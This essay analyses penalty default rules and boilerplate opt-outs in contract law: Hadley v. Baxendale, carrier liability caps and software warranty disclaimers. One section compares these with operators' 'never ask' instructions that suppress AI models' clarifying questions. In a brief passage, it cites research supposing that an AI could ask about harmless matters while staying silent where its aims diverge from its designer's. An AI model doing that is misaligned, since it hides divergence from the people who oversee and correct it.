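# Boilerplate opt-outs: how drafters answer penalty defaults, and whether AI operators answer clarification demands the same way

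## Penalty defaults, standard clauses and instructions to AI systems

A penalty default is a legal rule that lawmakers deliberately set against a party's wishes so that the party will write down what it wants instead. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner, working in the economic analysis of contract law, set out the idea in the Yale Law Journal in 1989. It caught on, and *Regulating Opt-Out* (Ayres, 2012) reported that a search of a law-journal database for "penalty default" or "information forcing default" returned 747 results.

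Drafters can easily avoid penalty defaults with boilerplate, standard wording copied from one document to the next with little or no change. A sentence of boilerplate can waive the default without disclosing anything about the party that used it. This problem occurs in carriage contracts, software licences, company charters and bonds. In a newer example, some AI models ask a question when their instructions are incomplete, and the businesses that deploy them can try to turn the questions off with one line of text.

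### Default rules and the ways out of them

A contract that covered every event would be what scholars call a complete contingent contract. No real contract comes close, so courts need rules for the gaps. A default rule applies unless the parties agree otherwise. In the United States, for instance, telemarketers may call a household's landline unless the household opts for do-not-call status. Craswell (1998), in *Contract Law*, a survey for an encyclopedia of law and economics, points out that defaults are unavoidable. Even a court that refused to enforce any incomplete contract would be applying a harsh default.

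The obvious way to choose a default is to copy what most parties would have written for themselves. Ayres and Gertner called this a majoritarian default. For example, a saved file stays on a computer's disk until someone deletes it, which is what nearly everyone who saves a file wants. Craswell gives two economic reasons for choosing contract rules this way. When an event is very unlikely, nobody will bother to write a term for it, so the court's rule will govern whatever its content and should therefore be a good one. When an event is likelier, the parties could write their own term, and a well-chosen default saves them the trouble.

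Penalty defaults instead fill a gap with a term the parties would not want, so that they will write their own. Many jurisdictions refuse to enforce an order for goods that gives a price and a delivery date but no quantity, which amounts to setting the quantity at zero. Since nobody places an order for zero, the rule makes sense only because it pushes buyers and sellers to write the number down, which spares a judge from guessing it. Craswell puts this example under the related heading of "formalities", because such a rule need not hurt one side more than the other and the information goes to the judge. In clearer cases of penalty defaults, the default disadvantages whichever party knows more.

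That party may know the law better than the other. Craswell imagines a buyer who wrongly believes that a seller who breaks the contract owes a large sum. If the default is a small sum, a seller who knows this can keep quiet, and the buyer may buy too little insurance. If the default is a large sum, a seller who wants to pay less has to put a clause in the contract, where the buyer can read it. The party may instead know something about itself. Buyers differ in how much they would lose if the goods failed. When the default payment is small, buyers with a lot at stake have reason to bargain for more, and by asking they reveal their stakes to the seller. Economists usually read *Hadley v. Baxendale*, the 1854 English case on lost profits, this way.

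Much of this literature did not address how a party gets out of a default. Ayres made that the subject of his 2012 article and introduced the term "altering rules" for rules that specify what words or acts are enough to displace a default. His best example is a Thai restaurant where mild food is the default and where, as a non-Asian customer, he struggled to find the words to displace it. He stressed that he wanted very, very spicy food and got something that the server later described as "only a three". The server would not tell him which words would have worked, though the Thai phrase *phet maak* worked better.

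Some terms apply to a contract unless the parties use particular words to exclude them. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, the model statute behind American sales law, a seller who wants to exclude the implied warranty of merchantability (roughly, a promise that the goods are fit for ordinary use) must mention the word "merchantability", though selling the goods "with all faults" also works. Such words or acts are an opt-out, and an opt-out that gives up a protection is a waiver.

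### The trouble with a standard sentence

The main objection to penalty defaults is that if a standard sentence is enough to escape the default, everyone uses the sentence and nobody reveals anything. Let *g* be what a party gains by escaping the default, and *c* what the escape costs in drafting, haggling and lawyers' time. The party escapes when *g* is greater than *c*, so someone who sees the escape in the contract can infer only that *g* exceeded *c*. Penalty defaults are designed to be unwelcome, so *g* is positive for nearly everyone they affect, while standard forms bring *c* close to zero. Nearly everyone then escapes, and the inference is worthless. Economists say that parties in different situations pool when they use the same words and separate when their words differ.

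Craswell writes that if a party can displace a default with one clause in a 30-page contract that nobody ever reads, the process "will not inform the other party at all". Pooling is a separate problem. When every seller uses the same disclaimer and buyers do read it, they can still learn that they have no warranty, but the disclaimer can't help them tell one seller from another. Boilerplate that buyers read may therefore defeat a default meant to sort people, but not one meant to teach them their legal position.

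Lawmakers can push *c* back up. Ayres proposes, among other measures, altering rules that require clear wording or a set password, penalties for drafters who opt out without giving adequate information, and opt-outs that take effect only if the contract recites sufficient reasons. Reasons are harder to copy than a password, although a form book could supply those too. Raising *c* also means that some parties won't bother to opt out. Lawmakers never meant a penalty default to stay in force, and Craswell warns that a party who finds opting out too expensive, or forgets to do it, ends up with a rule deliberately chosen to fit badly.

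Craswell notes that a business selling to the mass market has no use for knowing what each buyer has at stake if it cannot adjust its prices or precautions for individual buyers. Identical waivers in that market therefore lose no useful information. In other markets, the informed party has a motive to stay quiet. A buyer who faces a monopolist, for example, may hide how much a delivery matters for fear of a higher price.

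A waiver can itself be informative, as long as only some parties use it. Suppose that 100 businesses face the same default and that 20 of them have an unusual feature that readers want to know about. If all 100 sign the standard waiver, a reader who sees it on a contract still puts the chance of that feature at 20%. If the 20 sign and only 5 of the others do, the chance rises to 20 in 25, or 80%, even though the wording is the same, because most businesses without the feature left the waiver out.

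### Instructions to AI systems

Here, a developer is a company that trains an AI model, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. (OpenAI's own documents use "developer" for the businesses that build on its models.) An operator is a business or person that builds a product on a model made by someone else, and a user is whoever types into that product. The operator gives the model its standing instructions in a system prompt, a text the model receives before any user writes to it. When a bank puts a chat assistant on its website, the bank is the operator, its customers are the users, and an instruction to discuss only banking would go in the system prompt.

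Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, adds that operators often aren't following the conversation in real time, and that some run automated pipelines with no human user.

System prompts have gaps, just as contracts do. The comparison between contracts and AI instructions comes from *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018), which matches the standard explanations for incomplete contracts with the reasons designers misstate an AI system's reward function, the scoring rule that defines good behaviour for the system. People cannot think of everything, and working out more terms may not be worth the effort. Some things cannot be put in a form that a court or a learning algorithm could apply. Designers may also leave matters open on purpose, planning to return to them when they know more. Hadfield-Menell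 and Hadfield concluded that misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

The paper's illustration, taken from earlier work on AI accidents, is a robot that earns reward for moving boxes across a room. A vase appears in its path, and the robot keeps going because its reward function has no term for vases. A human mover whose contract also doesn't mention vases walks around the vase. Her contract comes with implied terms, because a court might make her pay for the breakage and her next employer might hear about it. The paper deals with reward functions, so applying the comparison to system prompts in ordinary English is a further step. It is a short one, because an operator who writes "handle our customers' refunds" leaves out at least as much as the mover's contract does.

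The gaps widen once a model can act. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025), which counts the 2018 paper among the most important earlier work on the subject, considers a user who tells an AI agent (a model that can plan and carry out tasks with other software) to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months, starting with $100,000. Kolt asks whether the agent needs to come back for the user's consent along the way and, if so, in which circumstances and how often.

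AI developers want their models to ask for clarification in some cases. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, which announced the company's published rules for its models, listed "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" as a default behaviour. In a later version of the rules, OpenAI (2025) wants the assistant to work out which of its actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and to ask as appropriate. Anthropic wants Claude to ask "in cases of genuine ambiguity". It also lets operators adjust or restrict Claude's default behaviours, which it defines as how Claude behaves without other instructions. Default rules in contract law similarly apply unless the parties agree otherwise.

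A clarifying question resembles a penalty default because it delays the operator's work until a person answers, and an unattended pipeline may have no one to answer. The operator can avoid the delay by writing down in advance what it wants, for example that the model should refund anything under $50 and send the rest to a manager. That is a tailored term, meaning its wording depends on the drafter's circumstances and so reveals something about them. But the operator can also avoid the delay with the equivalent of a boilerplate waiver, a line telling the model never to ask and just proceed, which takes seconds to write and would suit a bakery as well as a hospital.

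Ayres described a software version of this waiver. Microsoft Outlook made users confirm before opening an email attachment, and the confirmation window had a pre-ticked box that read "always ask before opening this type of file". A user who unticked it gave up all later confirmations for files of that type. In Ayres's terms, the user had changed the altering rule from two clicks to one. A blanket "never ask" instruction is broader, because it covers every task and every level of risk.

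The analogy between contracts and instructions to AI systems has limits. Developers presumably believe that most operators want a question when an instruction is truly ambiguous. If they are right, asking is a majoritarian default, though it inconveniences operators who would rather have speed. A valid disclaimer also settles that there is no warranty, whereas an instruction to "never ask" leaves the operator's refund policy unspecified, so the model has to guess. Strategic silence is a weaker explanation for gaps in instructions than for gaps in contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield doubted that accounts of contract gaps based on bargaining and secrecy apply as readily to machines and their designers, and an operator has little reason to hide its refund policy from its own assistant. Operators more likely leave gaps to save effort.

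An operator can opt out fairly easily when the stakes are low. Anthropic tells Claude to follow restrictive or unusual operator instructions as long as there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for them, even an unstated one. Its example is an airline that forbids its assistant to discuss current weather. Claude should give operators less benefit of the doubt as the potential for harm grows. Ayres would call this an altering standard, as opposed to a rule that requires magic words. It suggests that a bare "never ask" should carry more weight when the model is tidying a spreadsheet than when it is about to do something dangerous.

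### Four tests

A reader can judge how much an opt-out in a bond or system prompt reveals by asking who had to speak, whether drafters in different situations use the same wording, whether that wording varies with what is at stake, and whether it changes when circumstances change.

A penalty default draws out information only if the party it pushes to speak has some. Craswell notes that it may be unclear which party knows more, and that lawmakers must then decide the question either for a whole class of contracts or case by case. It also matters who receives the information. A quantity term helps a judge, perhaps years later; a damages clause helps the other party set a price; and an operator's instruction gives a model information it can use on the current task.

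Identical wording is a sign of pooling only where the drafters' situations differ. If a thousand sellers want the same term, they will all write the same clause, and the fault lies with whoever set the default, who could have chosen that term and made the clause unnecessary. Judging boilerplate therefore requires evidence about the drafters as well as a comparison of their texts.

A waiver can also reveal nothing when the drafter wrote it from scratch. A firm that puts the same homemade waiver into a $200 order and a $2 million order tells its counterparties nothing about how the two differ. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that an AI system's willingness to seek human input might signal that its aims match its designer's. They add that counting the requests would not be enough, since a system could ask about harmless matters and not ask where its aims diverge, so they would look at what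 the requests are about. Waivers should also be judged by what they cover. An operator that forbids questions about formatting but allows them about payments reveals something that an operator that forbids all questions does not.

Stickiness is the tendency of a clause or default to stay in place after the reasons for it have gone. (Ayres uses "sticky default" differently, to mean a default that lawmakers deliberately make hard to leave.) When a drafter revises a clause after a court ruling or a change in its business, readers can tell that somebody is still thinking about it, but if the clause survives every such change, they cannot tell whether the drafter still means it. Instructions to AI systems can become outdated quickly. An operator might write "never ask" for an assistant that only drafts emails, then connect it to the company's payment system a month later without changing the instruction.

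## Hadley v. Baxendale and the exclusion of consequential damages

The standard example of a penalty default is *Hadley v. Baxendale*, which the English Court of Exchequer decided in February 1854. Two partners ran a steam-powered flour mill in Gloucester. On 11 May 1853 the engine's crank shaft broke and the mill stopped. The engine's makers in Greenwich needed the old shaft as a pattern for a new one. The millers' servant told a clerk at the carriers Pickford & Co. that the mill had stopped and the shaft must go immediately. The clerk replied that if the carriers had it by noon, it would reach Greenwich the next day. The millers met the deadline and paid £2 4s, but the shaft arrived late because of the carriers' neglect, and the mill lost several more days of profit.

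The fuller Court of Exchequer report, which includes the pleadings and the lawyers' arguments, gives the sums in dispute. The millers claimed £300. The carriers paid £25 into court as enough to settle the claim, and the jury awarded another £25, for a total of more than twenty times the price of carriage. The carriers asked for a new trial, arguing that the judge should have told the jury to leave out the lost profits.

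The judge, Baron Alderson, ordered the new trial and set out a rule for the next jury. Someone who breaks a contract owes compensation for losses that arise naturally from the breach, and for losses that both sides could reasonably have expected when they made the contract. If the customer tells the carrier about special circumstances, the carrier also owes compensation for the losses that ordinarily follow from them. If the carrier knows nothing of them, it owes only what such a delay would cost customers in general. Lawyers use the term consequential damages for compensation for losses that a breach causes through the victim's particular situation, such as the lost profits in this case.

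Alderson then decided that most millers who send off a broken shaft lose no profit if it arrives late, because they might own a spare, or the rest of their machinery might also be out of order. An annotated teaching edition of *Hadley v. Baxendale* on the Chicago-Kent College of Law website points out that Alderson showed these things were possible and then treated them as normal, without any evidence about English mills.

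Alderson also wrote that the carriers had learned only that the article was a mill's broken shaft and that their customers were its millers. Yet according to the facts at the head of the report, the servant told the clerk that the mill had stopped. On those facts, the millers had disclosed what mattered and lost anyway. The carriers' lawyers argued that the clerk's duty was to enter the article and take the money, and that mere notice to him could not bind the firm to a special contract. Alderson treated communication as enough in principle, but the lawyers' point matters because telling a clerk something is much easier than getting a firm to agree to a term. The millers had first pleaded a promise to deliver by a fixed day, but they dropped that claim before trial.

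Sometimes the job itself makes the stakes clear. In an 1890 case also discussed in the teaching edition, a telegraph company turned a coffee dealer's order for 1,000 bags into one for 2,000, and the price of coffee then fell. The court held that the company could have foreseen the loss on the extra bags. The dealer hardly needed to add that money was at stake, because the company could see that from the order.

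### Why a shipper would speak

Ayres and Gertner read the rule as a penalty default aimed at customers like the millers. Such a customer bears its unusual loss unless it tells the carrier about the risk, in which case the carrier can take suitable precautions and charge for them. *The Questionable Ascent of Hadley v. Baxendale* (Adler 1999) sets out this argument before criticising it. Its notes credit earlier writers, among them William Bishop in 1983, with seeing that the rule could prompt parties to disclose information. Ayres and Gertner applied the idea to contract law generally.

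Alderson didn't mention carriers taking better care of urgent shafts, and his own reason had more to do with fairness. He wrote that if the carriers had known about the special circumstances, the parties might have agreed on special terms about damages, and that it would be "very unjust" to deprive them of that advantage.

To illustrate the economic argument, suppose a carrier serves 100 shippers. A delay costs 20 of them 1,000 each and the other 80 only 100 each. Delays happen on 10% of trips. Extra care costs the carrier 30 a trip and cuts the chance of delay to 5%.

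For a high-value shipper, extra care costs 30 and prevents an expected loss of 50 (5% of 1,000), a gain of 20. For a low-value shipper, it prevents an expected loss of 5, so it wastes 25. The best arrangement gives extra care to the 20 high-value shippers and ordinary care to the 80 low-value shippers, for a total gain of 400.

A carrier that can't tell the shippers apart won't take extra care under either rule. If it owes everyone full compensation, the average loss is 280, so extra care saves it 14 a trip (5% of 280) but costs 30. If it owes at most 100 per delay, extra care saves it only 5.

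In this example, the *Hadley* rule caps compensation at 100 unless the shipper arranges something else. If carriers compete, each charges only its expected costs. The basic cost of the journey is the same for everyone, so it is left out. A high-value shipper that stays silent pays 10 for its limited cover (10% of 100). It also bears the other 900 of any loss, an expected cost of 90, so its total is 100. If it asks for full cover, the carrier charges 30 for extra care and 50 for expected compensation (5% of 1,000). The total is 80, so the shipper is better off by 20.

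| Shipper and terms | Price for delay cover and care | Expected loss it bears itself | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-value, silent, liability capped at 100 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| High-value, speaks and gets full cover with extra care | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Low-value, silent, liability capped at 100 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Any shipper, full liability, everyone silent | 28 | 0 | 28 |

Low-value shippers already have coverage that matches their losses, so they say nothing. The carrier can infer that a shipper who asks has a lot at stake and that a silent one doesn't. This is a separating equilibrium, and it depends on competition. A carrier with no rivals could charge the high-value shipper 99 instead of 80, and even a small cost of asking would then outweigh the shipper's remaining gain of 1.

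If the default is full liability instead and no shipper speaks up, every ticket costs 28 (10% of 280). High-value shippers then pay less than it costs to cover them, so they have no reason to identify themselves. A low-value shipper, though, can save 18 by agreeing to a cap of 100 and paying 10. As Craswell explains, the choice of default determines which group has a reason to bargain. Once the 80 low-value shippers have asked for the cap, the carrier knows who the other 20 are, so it learns the same thing under either default.

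The cost of learning the information depends on how many requests are made. If each request costs 5, then 20 requests cost 100 and leave 300 of the 400 gain, while 80 requests cost 400 and use up the whole gain. At 10 per request, the 80 would still ask because each saves 18, and together they would spend 800 to produce a gain of 400. Adler gives a version of this as the usual defence of *Hadley*, which is that broad liability that people must disclaim wastes contracting costs in the ordinary case.

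### A printed exclusion on every ticket

A carrier facing full liability would print a sentence on every ticket limiting its liability to 100 rather than wait for 80 separate requests. Printing the sentence costs almost nothing and lets the carrier charge low-value shippers 10 while its rivals charge 28, so the rivals would probably print it too.

All 100 tickets then have the same wording, so a ticket picked at random still has a 20% chance of belonging to a high-value shipper. Better drafting would not have helped, because the carrier wrote the sentence without knowing what each shipper had at stake. The full-liability default pushes the carrier to disclose information, but the carrier can disclose only its own terms.

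The exclusion also puts the shippers back in the position they had under *Hadley*. A high-value shipper again faces a total of 100 if it accepts the printed terms and 80 if it gets an exception. If the exception costs 5 to obtain, the shipper still gains 15, so it asks for it. If the exception costs 40, the shipper would end up 20 worse off, so it stays silent. All 100 shippers then ship on the same terms, a pooling equilibrium, and the 20 high-value shippers don't get the extra care. Under the same exclusion, then, the carrier learns which shippers are high-value only if an exception costs less than 20.

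If an exception really takes 40 worth of people's time and gains only 20, it is more efficient for the shipper to stay silent. Craswell credits this point to a 1991 model by Lucian Bebchuk and Steven Shavell, in which the gains from disclosure may be smaller than the cost of communicating. But carriers can make exceptions harder than they need to be, for instance by requiring head office to approve any change to the printed terms. If a request could cost 5 but the carrier's procedures raise that to 40, the 20 shippers each miss a net gain of 15, or 300 in total.

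The wording of an exclusion can have a similar effect. Under Alderson's rule, a shipper who tells the carrier about an idle mill can make the lost profits recoverable. A clause that excludes all consequential damages also covers losses the carrier knew about, so telling a clerk is no longer enough and the shipper has to negotiate a change to the contract to recover those profits.

A carrier could avoid most of this by printing two prices, 10 for cover up to 100 and 80 for extra care with full cover. High-value shippers would save 20 by choosing the expensive ticket and low-value shippers would waste 70, so each group would choose the ticket that suits it without negotiating, whatever the legal default. The millers in *Hadley* tried something similar when their side told the clerk to make a special entry, if one was required, to hasten the delivery. The case report does not mention him making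 one.

### Whether contract law contains penalty defaults

In a 2006 Florida State University Law Review symposium on default rules, two scholars challenged penalty defaults. The legal scholar Eric Posner (2006) made a claim about existing law in *There Are No Penalty Default Rules in Contract Law*. The economist Eric Maskin took no position on existing law, which he called an empirical matter, and asked whether there is any theoretical reason to have such rules. Ayres (2006) replied to both in *Ya-Huh*. By his account, Posner denied that penalty defaults exist in contract law and Maskin seemed to deny that they are efficient.

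The rule in *Hadley* can be seen as either a majoritarian default or a penalty default, so it doesn't settle the argument with Posner. In the worked example, the cap suits 80 of the 100 shippers, who pay 10 for the cover they need. A court choosing a majoritarian default would pick the same rule, and Alderson appealed to what happens "in the great multitude of cases". For the other 20, the cap is a penalty they have reason to escape.

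Whether *Hadley* set a penalty default therefore depends partly on the definition. Strahilevitz and Luguri (2019), in *Consumertarian Default Rules*, explain that the classic penalty default, such as a quantity of zero, is undesirable for both parties. They add that Ayres and Gertner also included rules that burden only one party. The rule in *Hadley* does not burden the carrier, so it qualifies only under the broader definition. Adler's definition also requires that the judges intended to draw out information, and Alderson's remark about special terms is only weak evidence of that. Defining penalty defaults by their effects includes more rules than defining them by what the judges intended.

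Ayres's reply relied on the number of examples. Ayres later wrote that the reply had discussed "dozens of applications" of information-forcing defaults, in academic analysis and in the law. Academic proposals don't show what courts do, but Posner's title makes a universal claim, so one clear counterexample would disprove it. The refusal to enforce an order with no quantity comes close to being one, though Posner's side could cite Craswell's classification of it as a formality.

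Another candidate is *contra proferentem*, the doctrine that courts should read an ambiguous term against whoever drafted it. Boardman's *Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law* notes that Ayres and Gertner's article and Posner's critique had both mentioned it as a likely penalty default, but that nobody had seriously examined it. The doctrine gives an insurer a reason to write clearly, though perhaps not a strong one. If every insurer uses the same ambiguous clause, they all pay the same extra claims and can recover the money through higher premiums, so the standard wording may not change.

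### When high-value shippers stay silent

Adler accepted that a penalty default can in principle be the best rule, but he objected that high-value shippers might keep quiet under the *Hadley* rule even if disclosure were free and carriers competed. The usual model assumes that each shipper loses a fixed sum from a delay. Adler pointed out that losses vary, and that a high-value shipper may also be more likely to suffer a loss. If such a shipper identifies itself, the carrier will charge it more for ordinary cover as well as for the extra cover.

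Suppose the worked example is changed so that a delay costs a low-value shipper nothing four times out of five and 400 the fifth time, while it always costs a high-value shipper 1,000. The law caps compensation at 400. The carrier then expects to pay 8 per trip to a low-value shipper and 40 to a high-value shipper that stays silent. If no shipper discloses its value, each pays the average, 14.4. The high-value shipper also bears the 600 of its loss above the cap, an expected 60 per trip, so its total expected cost is 74.4. Disclosing would still cost it 80, so it saves 5.6 by staying silent, and the carrier takes no extra care.

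The low-value shippers fund this, because each pays 14.4 for cover worth 8. They could instead negotiate a ticket without cover, which would save each of them 6.4 on average but expose them to a loss of 400. If enough of them did that, the high-value shippers would lose their subsidy and the pool would collapse.

Adler also showed that identical shippers can behave differently. If the occasional loss and the cap fall from 400 to 300 and all 20 high-value shippers stay silent, each faces a total of 80.8, so some would prefer to speak and pay 80. Each one that speaks lowers the average cost of covering the silent shippers, and so lowers the price for those who remain silent. The process stops when 16 are silent and 4 speak, because the silent ticket then costs 10 and a silent high-value shipper's total is exactly 80, which gives it no reason to switch. The 4 are otherwise identical to the 16,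 so a reader can no longer conclude that a silent shipper has little at stake. Adler doubted that lawmakers could get the information they would need to predict such outcomes, and he called the task potentially "heroic".

He considered a repair in which the law would award every victim the same fixed sum, equal to the average loss of a low-value shipper. In the version with a cap of 400, that sum is 80 per delay. Silent shippers would cost the carrier the same amount whether their stakes were high or low, so the subsidy would disappear. A high-value shipper would face a total cost of 100 if silent and 80 if it spoke, so it would speak. But a shipper who lost nothing could still collect 80 and might invent a breach to get it, and a shipper who lost 400 would be badly undercompensated.

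If shippers are going to pool anyway, pooling under a liability cap may be worse than pooling under full liability. With the original losses of 1,000 and 100, if 70 of the 100 shippers are high-value and bargaining is too expensive for all of them, the carrier faces an average loss of 730 under full liability. Extra care saves it 36.5 a trip and costs 30, so it takes extra care with every shipment, for a total net gain of 650. With liability capped at 100, it takes no extra care and the gain is lost. Adler's notes report a related result from Bebchuk and Shavell, who found that a limited-liability rule under which nobody communicates cannot be optimal.

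Ayres and Gertner answered Adler in the same 1999 issue of the Stanford Law Review, as did Bebchuk and Shavell. In *Hadley reprise*, Adler reported that both pairs accepted that pooling could happen even where the informed party has market power. They denied that it was inevitable or necessarily common, and Adler agreed "emphatically" that penalty defaults may separate parties in a broad range of circumstances. They ended up agreeing about the theory, but how often shippers pool depends on the facts of particular markets, which the models do not supply.

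Even where separation works, choosing the cap is hard. Oren Bar-Gill's article in the 2006 symposium calculated the best cap for a model with many types of buyer and competing sellers. He found that when communication costs are low, the best cap is significantly higher than the average buyer's loss. Alderson's rule instead bases the cap on the usual loss from a delay, which is 100 in the original example, where the average loss is 280.

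### Exclusion clauses between businesses

American law generally lets businesses exclude consequential damages. The Uniform Commercial Code, for example, allows the exclusion in sales of goods unless it is unconscionable, meaning grossly unfair. Alan Schwartz and Robert Scott's *Contract Theory and the Limits of Contract Law* predicts that firms will contract out of legal rules that don't maximise the total value of the deal. If that is right, an exclusion might be very common because businesses prefer it, and copying it would not be a sign of carelessness.

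A count of clauses could not confirm this by itself. An exclusion might be common because few customers have much at stake, or because customers with a lot at stake find exceptions too expensive, as in the example where an exception costs 40. Those customers might also accept the exclusion and protect themselves by paying for a faster service, keeping a spare shaft or buying insurance.

It is hard to find published figures on how often commercial contracts exclude consequential damages or how often the parties negotiate the exclusion. The scholarship on *Hadley* relies mostly on models. In *Empirically Assessing Hadley v. Baxendale*, Geis (2005) took up the empirical question and began by dividing the theoretical answers into the majoritarian solution, the penalty default solution and the complications that varying losses introduce.

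The most useful data would cover the exceptions, such as a clause that excludes consequential damages but makes the carrier pay for lost production up to a stated sum. Such an exception is evidence of high stakes only if it appears more often in high-stakes contracts than in others, even if the lawyers negotiated it hard.

Researchers would also need drafts or interviews, because a signed contract doesn't show whether the customer asked for an exception and was refused. A supplier that refused may still have learned during the negotiation how much the customer stood to lose, and could have charged more or taken more care as a result. The supplier is much less likely to learn this when it sells a mass-market software licence, because the customer usually has nobody to ask.

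## Warranty disclaimers in software licences

In *Hadley*, the customer had to speak up or bear the loss, but American sales law puts that pressure on the seller. When a merchant sells goods of the kind it normally deals in, section 2-314 of the Uniform Commercial Code adds a warranty of merchantability to the contract. The goods must, among other things, pass without objection in the trade and be fit for their ordinary purposes, according to Open Casebook's *UCC 2-314, -315 and -714 Implied Warranties, Remedy for Breach of Warranty*.

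Section 2-316 is the altering rule, which sets out how a seller can exclude implied warranties. New York's version, which appears in the New York State Senate's *Exclusion or Modification of Warranties* (2014), requires an exclusion of the implied warranty of merchantability to use the word "merchantability" and, if written, to be conspicuous. An exclusion of the implied warranty that the goods suit the buyer's particular purpose must be written, clear and conspicuous, but needs no set wording. The section supplies a sentence that is sufficient: "There are no warranties which extend beyond the description on the face hereof." The words "as is" usually exclude both warranties at once. A disclaimer has no effect where it contradicts the seller's express promises.

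The Code's drafters wrote in the official comments, reprinted in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text*, that section 2-316 was aimed mainly at boilerplate, the "frequent clauses" that exclude all warranties, express or implied, and that they wanted to protect buyers from surprise. This aim is modest, because a seller can comply fully by telling the buyer that there is no warranty, without disclosing how often the product fails or why the seller won't warrant it.

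Courts have disagreed about whether software counts as goods under the Code, as Marotta-Wurgler noted in *Will Increased Disclosure Help?*. Software sellers include a disclaimer anyway, usually a paragraph in capital letters that offers the program "as is" and disclaims all implied warranties, including merchantability and fitness for a particular purpose. Either "as is" or the word "merchantability" could be enough, but the paragraph includes both.

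### What the licences contain

Florencia Marotta-Wurgler, a law professor at New York University, has done much of the quantitative research on software licences. *What's in a Standard Form Contract?* (Marotta-Wurgler, 2007) compared 647 licences with the default rules that would otherwise apply. Almost all the licences favoured the software company on balance. Larger companies had more one-sided terms and, among companies of similar size, so did younger ones. Business customers and the general public got similar terms, although a business that runs its accounts on a program presumably has more to lose than someone who uses it at home.

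Marotta-Wurgler and Giuseppe Dari-Mattiacci, a professor of law and economics at the University of Amsterdam, later studied how licences change. In *Learning in Consumer Standard Form Contracts*, a draft whose results they call preliminary, they compared the 2003 and 2010 licences of 264 companies in 114 software markets. Most of the companies were small, with median revenue of $1.7 million in 2003.

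| Share of licences that | 2003 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaim the implied warranties or say "as is" | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| Exclude consequential and similar damages | 90.2% | 92.4% |
| Cap damages at the purchase price or less | 51.9% | 55.3% |
| Disclaim any warranty against infringing others' intellectual property | 33.0% | 36.0% |
| Promise for a limited period that the software will work | 29.5% | 31.1% |
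| Disclaim without using conspicuous print | 26.1% | 23.1% |

(The draft's running text swaps the two years for the damages cap.)

A buyer learns almost nothing about a particular seller from the disclaimer, because nine sellers in ten use it. The same pooling occurred with the carrier's printed ticket. Suppose one seller in five has a program that fails often, and all of those sellers disclaim. At the 2010 rate, seeing the disclaimer raises the chance that a program fails often from 20% to only about 22%.

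Other clauses vary more. About three licences in ten include a limited promise that the software will work, and just over half cap damages at the price. A buyer comparing two programs would learn more from those clauses than from the disclaimer. The Code requires a written disclaimer of merchantability to be conspicuous, but roughly a quarter of licences had one that wasn't. Some of those sellers may have been relying on the words "as is", and others may have copied the paragraph without knowing why it was in capitals.

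If sellers disclaimed because they had the power to force bad terms on buyers, licences should be harsher in markets with few competitors. Marotta-Wurgler (2008), in *Competition and the Quality of Standard Form Contracts*, found little evidence of this. Companies with high and low market shares offered similar terms, as did companies in concentrated and unconcentrated markets. Whether a seller disclaims doesn't seem to depend much on price either. The products in the 264-company sample cost between about $15 and $12,000 in 2003, and a clause found in nine out of ten licences must cover most of that range.

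### What the seller never finds out

A company that disclaims a warranty may also deprive itself of information. Dari-Mattiacci and Marotta-Wurgler start from the idea that a seller often doesn't know what a warranty would cost, because the cost depends on how often the product fails, how much buyers lose and how many of them make a claim. A seller that keeps the implied warranty finds out from the claims it receives, while one that disclaims it saves the money but never learns the cost.

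The model has two periods with equal sales. Suppose the warranty is worth 10 per copy to buyers, and the seller can raise the price by 10. Honouring the warranty costs either 4 or 16 per copy, and the seller thinks there is a 40% chance that the cost is 4. Its expected cost is then 11.2 (40% of 4 plus 60% of 16), so offering the warranty in the first period loses 1.2 per copy on average.

The first period also reveals the true cost. If it is 4, the seller keeps the warranty and earns 6 per copy in the second period. If it is 16, the seller adds a disclaimer and loses nothing more. The expected gain in the second period is 2.4 (40% of 6), which more than covers the first period's expected loss, so the seller should offer the warranty. The chance to learn the cost lowers how likely the low cost must be for the warranty to be worth offering, from more than 50% to more than one third.

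A seller that sees a 30% chance that a warranty would be profitable will disclaim it in both periods. In three such cases out of ten the warranty would have been profitable, but the seller will never know. Dari-Mattiacci and Marotta-Wurgler call clauses "black holes" when they survive in this way after they have stopped serving their purpose.

The model therefore predicts that sellers will revise a term more often if their original choice exposed them to its costs. To test this, the two authors sorted 32 common licence terms by whether a seller's choice affects what it can learn. A seller learns about the implied warranty only by keeping the default. It learns about an express warranty only by departing from the default, because the law doesn't supply one. For other terms, the choice doesn't affect what the seller learns. It finds out whether a court suits it whichever one it picks, and it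 learns little from either limiting or allowing transfers of the program.

*Learning in Standard Form Contracts*, a draft by Marotta-Wurgler and Dari-Mattiacci (2019), reports that between 2003 and 2010 sellers revised 7.2% of the terms that had allowed them to learn and 3.4% of those that had not. For terms where the choice made no difference to learning, the rate was 5.2% whether or not the seller had started with the default. The gap was about the same between terms within the same contract, so it isn't just the result of some companies rewriting everything. It also appeared both where sellers learned by keeping the default (7.3% against 3.2%) and where they learned by opting out (7.1% against 3.5%). Their summary for an Oxford law blog described the terms that allowed learning as "several times more likely" to change, but the draft's figures make them about twice as likely. The published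 version, *Learning in Standard-Form Contracts Theory and Evidence* (2022), adds interviews with companies' in-house lawyers that support the result.

These figures combine many terms, and the warranty term contributes little to them. In 2003, 235 of the 264 licences disclaimed the implied warranties, and in 2010, 241 did. That net change of six companies is too small to show what anyone learned from warranty claims.

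For terms where sellers learn by keeping the default, sellers moved from the default to an opt-out in 4.4% of all observations and moved back in only 1.3%. Perhaps they dropped those defaults because experience had shown them to be expensive. But the data would look the same if a small company had hired its first lawyer and received the standard form, and companies with lawyers did change their terms more often. However, sellers showed no special tendency to abandon defaults on terms where neither choice would teach them anything, which counts against the lawyer explanation.

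A disclaimer also doesn't cut a seller off from all information. The model leaves out what sellers learn from competitors, court cases and news reports. About two thirds of the licences included at least 31 days of maintenance and support in the price, so many sellers that disclaimed the warranty would still have heard when their programs failed. But they wouldn't have learned how many of the affected customers would have demanded compensation, or how much.

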